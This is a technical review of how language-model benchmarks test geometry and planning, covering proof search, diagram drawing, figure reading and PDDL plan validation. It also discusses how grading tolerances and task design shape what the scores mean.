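The cylinders in the first row are 20 centimetres long with a radius of 5 centimetres, and the joined solid has a volume of about 2,450 cubic centimetres. An error of 5% is about 123 cubic centimetres, roughly the volume of a cube with 5-centimetre edges. The threshold therefore accepts a model that ignored the number of sides in the prompt. It would also accept a solid with a visible notch, if the surface was closed and passed the other checks. That may be acceptable for testing whether the model understands how the solids fit together, but a machine shop would reject the part.

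Hide and Seek has the opposite problem. Vira and Harris estimate that a person in full view covers about 600 pixels, 15 across and 40 high. The score reaches zero at 200 visible pixels, a third of one person. A person is half a metre wide, so each column of pixels is about 3.3 centimetres wide. If one person out of 200 stands 3.3 centimetres too far to the side, the score drops by 0.2, and at 17 centimetres it reaches zero. This fits the story, since a sniper needs only one target, but it means a nearly perfect arrangement can get the same score as one that leaves the whole crowd in the open.

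Rodionov and colleagues set narrower limits for most of their questions about rooms. A distance or an angle may be off by 2%, and some areas by 5%. When they varied these limits, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. Any tester can run the same check. Their path question is more troublesome. The model has to find the shortest route between two pieces of furniture while keeping a set distance from everything else. The grader reports whether the route is valid and whether its Fréchet distance from one stored route is within 0.6 metres. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one route and a dog walk the other, with neither turning back.

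In living rooms, 53.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's routes were valid, but only 24.7% were close enough to the stored route. For Qwen3-Coder the figures were 37.3% and 12.3%. Some of the valid routes that failed the closeness test were presumably too long and should have failed. Others may have been just as short but gone around the other side of a table, the same problem as the rectangle with two diagonals. A route can also be close to the stored one without being valid. In kitchens, 36.2% of Devstral Small's routes were close enough but only 34.2% were valid, so at least some of the close ones must have broken the rules about clearance or collisions. A grader that checked each route for collisions and compared its length with the shortest possible would accept either way around the table and reject detours.

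## Competition geometry: solving, proving and drawing

A competition geometry problem is usually a few lines of text without coordinates. Testers can turn it into several quite different tests, at least four of which people call "geometry benchmarks". The example here is a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are both 13 long, BC is 10, and D is the midpoint of BC.

| The model produces | Example | How the tester grades it | What a pass requires |
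|---|---|---|---|
| A number | What is the area of the triangle? | A program compares the reply with 60 | The right number, by any method |
| A proof | Show that the angles at B and C are equal | A proof checker tests each step against its rules | A valid reason for every step |
| A diagram | Draw the triangle and mark D | A program measures the figure, or a second model compares it with a reference picture | Every object present and every relation correct |
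| A direct judgement | A is (5, 12), B is (0, 0) and C is (10, 0). Is the triangle symmetric about the line x = 5? | A program compares the reply with "yes" | The right answer, with no working |

A model can calculate the correct answer to a triangle problem without working out what the triangle looks like. It can also draw the triangle accurately even if it can't explain why two of the angles are equal. Many benchmarks take their problems from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires proofs in ordinary prose, and human markers score each one out of 7.

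### How a symbolic prover works

A symbolic geometry prover stores facts as short statements in a fixed language. For the triangle above, the given fact is AB = AC and the goal is "angle ABC = angle ACB". The prover also has a list of rules, each of which says that if certain statements hold, another one does too. Suppose it has only four:

1. If M is the midpoint of PQ, then MP = MQ, and M lies on the segment PQ.
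2. Every segment is equal to itself.
3. If the three sides of one triangle equal the three sides of a different triangle, their matching angles are equal.
4. An angle stays the same if another point on the same arm replaces the point that names the arm.

The program applies every rule to every combination of known statements, adds whatever follows, and repeats until a full round adds nothing new. With only A, B and C in the figure, there is no second triangle for rule 3, so the program stops almost at once without deriving the goal.

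We now add the point D. Rule 1 gives DB = DC and rule 2 gives AD = AD. The triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so by rule 3 the angles ABD and ACD are equal. D lies on BC, so by rule 4 these are the angles ABC and ACB, and the proof is finished.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanGeo*, print this proof beside one from AlphaGeometry, a prover from Google DeepMind. AlphaGeometry's version takes one step and no added point, because its rule list already says that equal sides give equal base angles. Whether a problem needs an extra point therefore depends on the rules as well as the problem. (Even the four rules above would do without D if rule 3 allowed the program to compare triangle ABC with its own mirror image, a proof usually credited to Pappus.)

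Rule 3 also makes the angles ADB and ADC equal. They add up to 180 degrees, so each is 90, but none of the four rules covers that arithmetic. Modern provers collect all the equations about angles, lengths and ratios and solve them as a system of linear equations. They then apply the rules again, using the results as new facts. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls this combination of rules and algebra DDAR.

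Choosing which points to add to the figure is the difficult part. Even a small figure has dozens of possible midpoints, intersections and reflections, and each added point creates more. An olympiad proof may need several added points.

### Thirty olympiad problems

The AlphaGeometry team published IMO-AG-30, a set of 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022 that was the standard test for geometry provers for two years. The earlier approach, Wu's method, turns the problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. AlphaGeometry instead uses DDAR, a symbolic deduction engine, and has a language model propose a new point whenever the deduction stalls. The team trained that model on about 100 million computer-generated problems.

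| Method | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, as the AlphaGeometry team reported it | 10 |
| Wu's method, in a later rerun | 15 |
| DDAR with no added points, Duan and colleagues' version | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 announced, 24 valid |
| The same DDAR with randomly added points | 25 |
| HAGeo | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 and TongGeometry | 30 |

HAGeo, a system Duan and colleagues introduced in December 2025, runs on ordinary processors and has no neural network. The deduction program stores coordinates for one example of the figure, so HAGeo can calculate where any new point would fall and check for coincidences, such as three lines through one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds at most six points, most of them of this kind, and runs the deduction again. It makes up to 4,096 such attempts per problem.

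Duan and colleagues also tried adding points at random, which solved 25 problems, one more than AlphaGeometry's valid total. The comparison is not quite fair to AlphaGeometry's language model, because the random points were paired with a better deduction engine. Their version of the engine, DDAR, takes 1.75 seconds on an average problem, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's, and it can also handle a point defined in two ways. But the same engine solves only 15 problems without added points, so the random points account for the other ten.

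AlphaGeometry lost credit for its 25th problem because Duan and colleagues found a mistake in its proof of Problem 1 from 2020. One step assumes that three points lie on a line, which no earlier step had established. A program's proof is only as reliable as the program's rules and their implementation. Duan and colleagues had an IMO gold medallist read HAGeo's proofs.

Random search does much worse on harder problems. Duan and colleagues assembled 409 olympiad problems that users of a Chinese mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. With 2,048 attempts per problem, random points solved 204 problems and HAGeo solved 263, while AlphaGeometry solved 177 with a roughly comparable amount of search. With four times as many attempts, random points solved 218, including three of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher, and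 HAGeo solved 287, including nine of those 65.

### What a high score shows

If a program can solve 25 of 30 problems by adding points at random, a score of 25 is poor evidence of geometric insight. A neural network with that score may have learned which points are useful to add, or it may just supply enough varied points for a fast deduction engine to find the proofs.

The search's results aren't directly comparable with a student's, because somebody must first translate each problem into the prover's language. This translation is hard to automate. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o for it, fewer than 20% of the problems came out in a form that passed a numerical check. *NL2AGBench* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on translating 48 problems from English into AlphaGeometry's language. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 75% without worked examples. Gemini 3.1 rose from 62.5% to 83.3%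 when the prompt included 54 examples. These figures may be too high, because a translation passes if AlphaGeometry runs it successfully, and one that states a different true theorem could also pass.

A language model that reads a problem in English and writes out a proof has to translate the problem, choose which points to add to the figure and make the deductions itself, with no engine to try every rule. Its score therefore seems to be evidence of much more ability than the same score from a system with such an engine, which makes the conditions of the test as important as the score. The score still doesn't show whether the model pictures the figure, since a model can turn a whole problem into coordinates and finish it with algebra.

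By 2026 general models were solving every problem on the real olympiad exam. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points in 2025. In July 2026 RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu, and Huawei both announced perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). An investor who gave the same problems to four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, reported 42 points for each. Geometry is one of the olympiad's four subjects, so a perfect score requires solving the geometry problems.

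*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry, which wrote its proofs in plain language without a formal prover or other tools. The entry scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Two separate sets of model graders had put the total at about 32 because both gave too much credit on the two problems the system had failed. Tests that use a model to grade prose proofs will probably accept some that are convincing but wrong.

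Lean, a general-purpose proof checker, removes that problem by accepting a proof only if every step follows from axioms and earlier theorems. Song and colleagues built a library of 260 geometry theorems for Lean and a test of 122 problems, including the IMO geometry problems since 2000. A Lean proof must also cover cases that a diagram doesn't show. For example, when two circles cross at two points, a line through one of those points can meet the circles again at A and C, either on the same side of that point or on opposite sides. Song and colleagues write that AlphaGeometry would treat only one of these cases.

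Song and colleagues tested six models from 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 27.05% of the problems within four attempts, and no model proved any of the 62 at olympiad level. The scores were probably low partly because the library was new to the models, which saw it only in the prompt. When Song and colleagues trained a model on material generated from the library, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 2.52% to 10.92%. The six models are now more than a year old, and given the olympiad results since then, current ones would very likely do much better. LeanGeo doesn't fully guarantee that a proof is correct, because it uses an outside solver for small steps and Lean does not yet recheck that solver's reasoning.

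### Drawing the figure

Models usually draw by writing a program, which can crash even when the geometry is right, or run and draw the wrong figure. For example, a model might place A, B, C and D correctly but pass one argument too many to the command that prints a label, so the program stops with an error and produces no picture. Another program might run without errors but put D at (5.4, 0) instead of (5, 0). The picture looks fine, but D is not the midpoint of BC and AD is not perpendicular to BC.

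In *Solving Is Not Drawing*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 954 competition problems with human-made diagrams and asked five models to draw each figure once in the Asymptote drawing language. The models saw only the problem in one condition and also saw a full solution in the other. On average, 36.14% of the programs compiled, meaning they ran and produced a picture. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then scored each picture by comparing it with the human-made one. The paper reports these scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

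These scores must leave out the programs that failed. Kimi K2.5 averaged 53.2 when it saw only the problem, but just 22% of its programs compiled, so its average could not have been above 22 with failures counted as zero. Counting them that way changes the ranking:

| Model, given only the problem | Programs that compiled | Average score of the pictures | Average with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
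| Gemini 3.1 Flash-lite | 59.3% | 45.2 | 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.3% | 51.0 | 21.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38.6% | 45.0 | 17.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.0% | 53.2 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.8% | 46.4 | 9.7 |

Both columns of averages depend on more than drawing ability. The pictures that Kimi K2.5 produced may come from easier problems, and the last column mostly reflects how well each model knows Asymptote. The last column is still the more useful one for readers who need a finished figure. To test whether models understand the figure, it would be better to fix the syntax errors first and then grade the geometry.

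Peng and colleagues conclude that solving a problem and drawing it are separate abilities. That may well be true, but they didn't have the five models solve the problems. Instead, they compared the drawings with published scores on the 2025 AIME. For OpenAI, they used scores for the whole GPT-5 line, not for GPT-5.4-mini, the small model that did the drawing. The instructions also required a descriptive title and axis labels with units, which suit a data chart but not an olympiad figure. And a model that saw only the problem could lose marks for leaving out a helper line that appears in the reference solution. However, another result suggests that drawing is the obstacle. When the models also saw the solution, the picture scores of all five fell, by 8.5 points for GPT-5.4-mini and by less than 3 for each of the others.

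*GeoBuildBench* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2026) grades the figure by measuring it. Its 489 tasks come from Chinese textbook-style problems, and the model draws each figure by writing a program in a small construction language. To pass, the program has to run without errors, produce every required object, and satisfy every listed condition within a small numerical tolerance. The misplaced D would fail here, because BD would be 5.4 and CD only 4.6. Helper lines are not penalized, because the figure isn't compared with a reference picture. The model gets up to five attempts, and after each one it sees the picture and a list of what is wrong.

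GPT-5.1 completed 78.9% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 75.3%, compared with 42.2% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 21.3% for Llama 3.2 90B. Most failures came from missing objects and broken conditions, and relatively few from programs that crashed. The top two scores are far higher than the 36.14% above, but the two tests differ in many ways, including the models, the difficulty of the problems, the drawing language and the number of attempts. The extra attempts can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.55 attempts when it succeeded, so at least 45% of its successes came on the first attempt.

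As in the cell-filling task, a pass doesn't show that the model pictured anything, because the construction language also accepts calculated coordinates. When Kim and colleagues withheld the pictures from the two weaker models, Qwen3-VL's score fell by 3.1 percentage points and Llama's rose by 1.8, so seeing the drawing made little difference to either. *GGBench* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2025) supplies text, code and pictures for the steps of 1,411 constructions, so a tester can find the step where a drawing went wrong.

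Newer models can probably beat both sets of results. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and several of the five models Peng and colleagues tested were small, cheap versions even when new. Compile rates should improve fastest, since a model that can run its program and read the error message can fix most syntax errors itself.

### Reading a figure from code or coordinates

*GeoGramBench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reverses the drawing task. Each of its 500 problems gives the model a question and the program that draws the figure, and the answer is a number. The program may contain the answer. For example, if it draws BC from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and the question asks for the length of BC, the model only has to read the code. Luo and colleagues looked for such leaks by hand, then rescaled the coordinates or hid the values that revealed the answer.

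Luo and colleagues tested 19 models, with eight replies to each problem. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 75.01%. It got 90.44% on figures with one or two simple shapes and 84.59% on figures with several related parts, but only 39.26% on the hardest group, which includes solids, folding and rotation. No model reached 50% on that group. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that models can identify the parts of a figure but struggle to combine them. They also found that models usually calculate with coordinates and rarely add helper lines.

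Flaws in the questions may explain some of the low scores on volumes, the hardest group. GPT-5 scored 21.76% there and the older o1 scored 36.20%, although GPT-5 did better on both easier groups. A flat drawing of a solid leaves out depth, and hiding values to prevent leaks can remove information that a solver needs. Either could make a question unanswerable, so it would make sense to check the volume questions before attributing the low scores to the models. Models newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, may have raised the score on the hardest group, while the easiest group left little room for improvement.

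Unlike all of these tests, *NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) does not allow the model to write out any working before it answers. Its 2,500 items cover 25 kinds of simple question, such as whether three points lie on a line, whether two segments are parallel, or where the midpoint of a segment is. Each item comes as text with coordinates, as a picture of dots, and as a picture with the lines drawn in. Software forces the reply into a short template, and a reply that includes any working scores zero even if the answer is correct. Numerical answers may be off by up to 0.5.

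The best of more than 45 models scored about 65% on the multiple-choice items, while paid crowd workers scored about 74.5%. Eight of the eleven kinds of multiple-choice question have two options and three have three, so random guessing would score about 45% if the right answers are evenly spread. Corrected for guessing, the scores fall to about 36% for the best model and 53% for the crowd workers, so neither did especially well.

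Abdullaeva and colleagues want to measure an immediate sense of geometry, but the text version also tests mental arithmetic. To see that (−7, 4), (1, 0) and (9, −4) lie on one line, a solver has to do four subtractions to find that each step goes 8 to the right and 4 down. Some numerical items ask for the radius of the circle inside a triangle, which has to be calculated from three pairs of coordinates. The crowd workers, who answered from the dot pictures, scored 0% on segment lengths and crossing points.

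Abdullaeva and colleagues took CLIP, a program that turns an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple linear classifier on its output to answer eight of the yes-or-no questions from the pictures. With the lines drawn in, the classifier was right 92.6% of the time, or 97.4% when they trained CLIP as well. So the kind of image data that vision models start from contains the information needed for the answer, but the models fail to use it. However, the classifier had 10,000 training pictures for each question, while the models had none.

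The only proprietary models in the test were GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, all from April 2025. A current model allowed to write out its working would almost certainly get nearly all of these items right, but those replies would score zero under the rules. To update the result, a tester would have to run newer models with reasoning switched off.

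## Building and grading planning tasks

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action changes which actions are possible next, so whether a plan is correct depends mostly on the order of its actions. In a drawing task, the order in which the model places the points rarely matters, because the program grades the finished figure.

A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, such as that a truck is in Leeds and that a road connects Leeds to York. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Driving from Leeds to York requires the truck to be in Leeds and the road to exist. Afterwards the truck is in York and no longer in Leeds. The goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end. These definitions don't refer to space, so the facts could also be about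 bank accounts or allergies.

### Writing the problem in PDDL

The standard notation for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. The International Planning Competition (IPC), in which planning programs compete on the same problems, uses it. Each problem consists of a domain file, which defines the kinds of fact and the actions, and a task file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Any number of tasks can share one domain file.

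In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table, x is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds x | All three preconditions |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
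| Stack x on y | The hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | Both preconditions |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds x, y is clear | All three preconditions |

In PDDL, the third row looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
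               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The names with question marks stand for any two blocks, and "not" marks a fact that becomes false. Facts not listed in the effects stay the same.

### Checking a plan one action at a time

Suppose C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

| Step | Action | On the table | Stacked | Clear | In the hand |
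|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A, B | C on A | B, C | Nothing |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | A, B | | A, B | C |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B, C | | A, B, C | Nothing |
| 3 | Pick up B | A, C | | A, C | B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | A, C | B on C | A, B | Nothing |
| 5 | Pick up A | C | B on C | B | A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | C | A on B, B on C | A | Nothing |

No plan is shorter. C has to end up on the table, because it is at the bottom of the tower, so all three blocks must move. Each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

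A plan validator is a verifier that works through a plan in this way. Before each action it looks up the preconditions in the current state, then it applies the effects, and at the end it checks the goal. Suppose a model returns the same six actions but moves A before B:

1. Unstack C from A
2. Put down C
3. Pick up A
4. Stack A on B
5. Pick up B
6. Stack B on C

The first four actions work and leave A on B, with C beside them. The fifth requires B to be on the table, the hand to be empty and B to be clear. The first two conditions hold, but A is on top of B, so the validator rejects the plan. A grader that only checked whether the reply contained the right actions would have accepted the plan.

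A plan can also fail without breaking a rule. If the model stops after the fourth action of the correct plan, every action is possible, but A is still on the table, so the goal check fails.

Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. Completing either half of the goal first blocks the other. A model that puts A on B first has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, which takes only two actions, A ends up at the bottom of a tower of three. The correct plan starts by putting C on the table, which achieves neither half of the goal.

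The usual validator is VAL, which can report where a plan fails and suggest how to repair it. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) used VAL instead of comparing replies with a stored plan, because a problem can have several correct plans. Validation also catches steps that people leave out. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) illustrates planning with three blocks on a table, an empty hand and the goal of putting block a on block b, and gives the solution as one action, stacking block a on block b. Under the rules above, a validator would reject this plan because the hand has not picked up block a.

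The same method works for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, where the tester can list every effect in advance. If the effects depend on physics, as when a model digs a ditch to drain a field, the tester needs a simulator.

### Any plan or the shortest

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem in which a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions solve it: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4 also unnecessarily moved red from blue to the table, for a total of six actions. Its plan passes if any valid plan is accepted but fails if the shortest is required.

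An IPC score falls between these two and divides the cost of the best known plan by the cost of the submitted plan. GPT-4's six-action plan would score 4/6, or 0.67. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic et al., 2026) uses this kind of score to grade planning programs that a language model wrote and improved over many rounds. The programs averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for leading planners and 0.64 for a model that reasoned step by step.

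If a grader accepts any valid plan, a model may not need to search for one. In Blocksworld, a solver can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it often did this. A large Blocksworld task without a limit on plan length therefore mainly tests whether a model can keep track of a long sequence of actions rather than find a clever one.

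Models may also do well on the stricter test of finding the shortest plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 often found the shortest possible Blocksworld plans, up to a problem size where it began to fail intermittently. LAMA, a classical planner, produced longer plans than necessary as the towers grew. But LAMA is designed first to find any plan, and putting every block on the table before rebuilding adds few moves when nearly every block has to come down anyway.

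### Plain language or PDDL

PlanBench states its problems in English. A program fills in a sentence template for each fact, and another translates the model's reply back into PDDL so that VAL can check it. Corrêa and colleagues skip both translations and give the model the PDDL files.

The wording of a planning task affects the score. Huang and Zhang wrote Blocksworld descriptions in three styles, from a near word-for-word rendering of PDDL to the way an ordinary person might explain the task. Models did worse as the text became more natural. Natural descriptions omit details, such as the fact that a hand is no longer empty once it has picked up a block. Inferring these details is part of understanding the request, but a tester who wants to measure planning alone should state them.

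In a third arrangement, the model translates the description into PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. On 100 Blocksworld problems in the most PDDL-like style, GPT-4o solved 33 by itself and 60 with a planner. The second figure measures only GPT-4o's translation, since the planner did all the planning. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, planned well without a planner.

### Fresh problems of a suitable difficulty

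Blocksworld problems and their solutions have been in print for decades, so a model may have seen a published instance in training. New instances prevent it from recalling a particular plan, but it can still recall how to solve Blocksworld. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) addresses both problems. It replaces object names in three well-known domains with partly random strings and adds two new domains, about balancing loads and about a hospital. The renaming hides little, since "airplane_1" becomes "air_4f77ec".

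A generator also needs a measure of difficulty. Debnath and colleagues compared how well different measures predict the length of the shortest plan, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly. The most obvious measure, the number of objects, did only moderately well, averaging 0.66 across three domains. The number of goal facts not yet true averaged 0.80 across the same domains, and a standard planning heuristic called h_add reached 0.93.

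Under this heuristic, no fact ever becomes false. In the three-block problem above, putting B on C takes two actions, and putting A on B takes three, because C has to come off A first. The estimate is 5 and the true length is 6. The estimate omits putting C down, because the hand counts as empty even while it holds a block.

Plan length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, however. The optimal plans in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* range from 2 to 63 actions, and some of the long ones are easy. In the Gripper domain, a robot carries balls from room to room, so a long plan repeats one short pattern. A six-action Blocksworld plan can be harder if the goals interfere with each other.

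### PlanBench and the claim that models cannot plan

PlanBench was the standard planning test for language models for several years. It has eight kinds of question, including writing a plan, checking someone else's and revising one after an unexpected event. When asked to write plans in Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems, or 34%. When the prompt asked for the shortest plan, it solved 198. An older model, InstructGPT-3, solved 41 and 35 respectively. These problems are small by the standards of automated planning. Corrêa and colleagues point out that they have at most 5 blocks and that none needs more than 16 steps.

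Valmeekam and colleagues also tested obfuscation, replacing the meaningful names in a problem while leaving its structure unchanged. One version used misleading words: picking up a block became "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". The correct plan for the three-block problem then becomes feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. Renaming doesn't make the problem harder for a classical planner, but GPT-4's score fell from 206 to 26 with the misleading words and to 12 with random strings.

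Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's success with the ordinary names was probably due to pattern matching, because reasoning would still have worked after the names changed. Other researchers reached similar conclusions, and the view that language models cannot plan became common. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* tested o1 and described progress on PlanBench as surprisingly slow.

The results supported the narrower claim that GPT-4 could not plan reliably under the test conditions and depended heavily on familiar words. They did not settle whether language models in general can plan, though success by newer models could.

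### 360 harder problems

Corrêa and colleagues chose eight domains from the 2023 IPC and generated 45 new tasks in each, using the competition's size ranges. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL checked each reply, and any valid plan counted. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings and repeated the test.

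| Solver | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

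These results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 actions. If a model had an independent 99.9% chance of getting each action right, it would complete a plan of that length less than one time in five.

How well language models compare with planners depends on which planner is used. Earlier studies usually used LAMA, and GPT-5 solves one more task than LAMA does. But it solves 29 fewer than Scorpion Maidu, which, like DecStar, won a track of the 2023 competition. Different planners also suit different domains. Adding up the best of the three planners' scores in each domain gives 253 tasks, so running all three on every task would solve at least that many, which is more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solves.

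Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. Each planner was limited to 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task, and typically needed only seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 takes up more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on specialised chips. The models had no comparable limit, and the planners might have solved more tasks with more time and memory. Somebody who already has a problem in PDDL would normally run a planner first, because it uses fewer computing resources and produces only valid plans, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks.

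Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in early 2026 and is no longer Google's strongest model, so current models would probably solve more. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from 20 with GPT-4.1 to 205 with GPT-5, released only four months later, mainly to training for reasoning. Newer papers don't necessarily test newer models. Debnath and colleagues' study appeared in October 2026 but used Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, from the same month, includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Failure rates from either paper are a poor guide to what a current model can do.

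### What random names reveal

The loss from random names shrinks as the models improve. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its solved tasks, GPT-5 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Meaningful names seem to reduce how much reasoning it needs more than they affect whether it can solve a task.

But random names don't always hide the domain. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Recognition doesn't seem to be what kept its score up, since the score fell slightly less in the domains it didn't recognise. It solved 141 tasks there with ordinary names and 134 with random ones, a loss of 5%. In the recognised domains it went from 104 to 97, a loss of 7%.

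The totals don't show some of the noise in individual domains. In Transport, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 tasks with ordinary names and 34 with random ones, although random names should make the tasks harder. With one attempt per task, a difference of four tasks in a domain may be luck.

Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and fact names. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40% of the tasks, respectively. The tasks and their shortest plans stayed the same, so the drop comes from the names. The drop from 27 solved tasks to 16 is too small to show whether each step of renaming lowers the score equally.

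Replacing familiar words with symbols can also improve results. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, asked models to write a Python program for a whole domain instead of a plan for one task. Some of the programs solved more problems when the model had seen only symbols, with "(p2 o1 o3)" in place of "(at dog kitchen)". To write a general program, a model has to follow the formal rules, and familiar words may sometimes interfere with this. Chen and colleagues say that more experiments are needed.

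### How spatial the tasks are

The eight planning domains vary widely in how much position matters. People often describe planning tests as tests of spatial reasoning because many of the stories involve moving things.

| Domain | Task | Role of space | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | Make sandwiches and serve them to children, some with allergies | Only which table a child sits at | 44 | 23 |
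| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | A path to the gate | 45 | 30 |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | What is on what, without distances | 34 | 29 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors in a lift | Which floor each person is on | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | Waypoints and the routes between them | 16 | 31 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | A road network | 30 | 33 |
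| Floortile | Paint a floor in a pattern with robots | A grid | 25 | 21 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | A grid | 15 | 22 |

Childsnack has no geometry. Its difficulty is in allocating ingredients, and the same problem could be about assigning staff to shifts. Blocksworld has spatial relations but no sizes, distances or angles, and "on" could mean "reports to" in a company's chain of command. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* uses this to restate Blocksworld as an abstract graph-rewriting problem. Transport includes distances between places, but they don't affect the score when any valid plan passes.

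Sokoban is arguably the most spatial of the planning tasks. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner can't be moved again, and a wall two squares away can determine whether a push is safe. But PDDL has no built-in grid, so the task file lists which squares are adjacent and in which direction, and the model has to work out the layout from that list.

The results by domain don't show a consistent weakness at spatial planning in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It solved fewer Sokoban tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu (15 to 22) and more Spanner tasks (45 to 30), but it also did better than the planner on Floortile, which is on a grid like Sokoban. Its largest deficit was on Rovers, where the layout is only a network of routes.

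Results on Spanner probably reveal more about the planners than about the language models. The agent can't walk back, and each spanner works only once, so the sensible plan is to pick up every spanner on the way. A heuristic that ignores how actions make facts false counts one spanner as enough for every nut, so a planner using it may leave the others behind. To find the sensible plan, a language model only has to account for spanners wearing out.

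The domains also differ in plan length, number of objects and whether a mistake can be undone. Since the tasks in each domain range from tiny to enormous, a domain score mostly shows how large a task the solver could handle. To isolate the effect of space, a tester could write two versions of one task with the same structure, number of objects and plan length, one set on a grid and the other described without locations.

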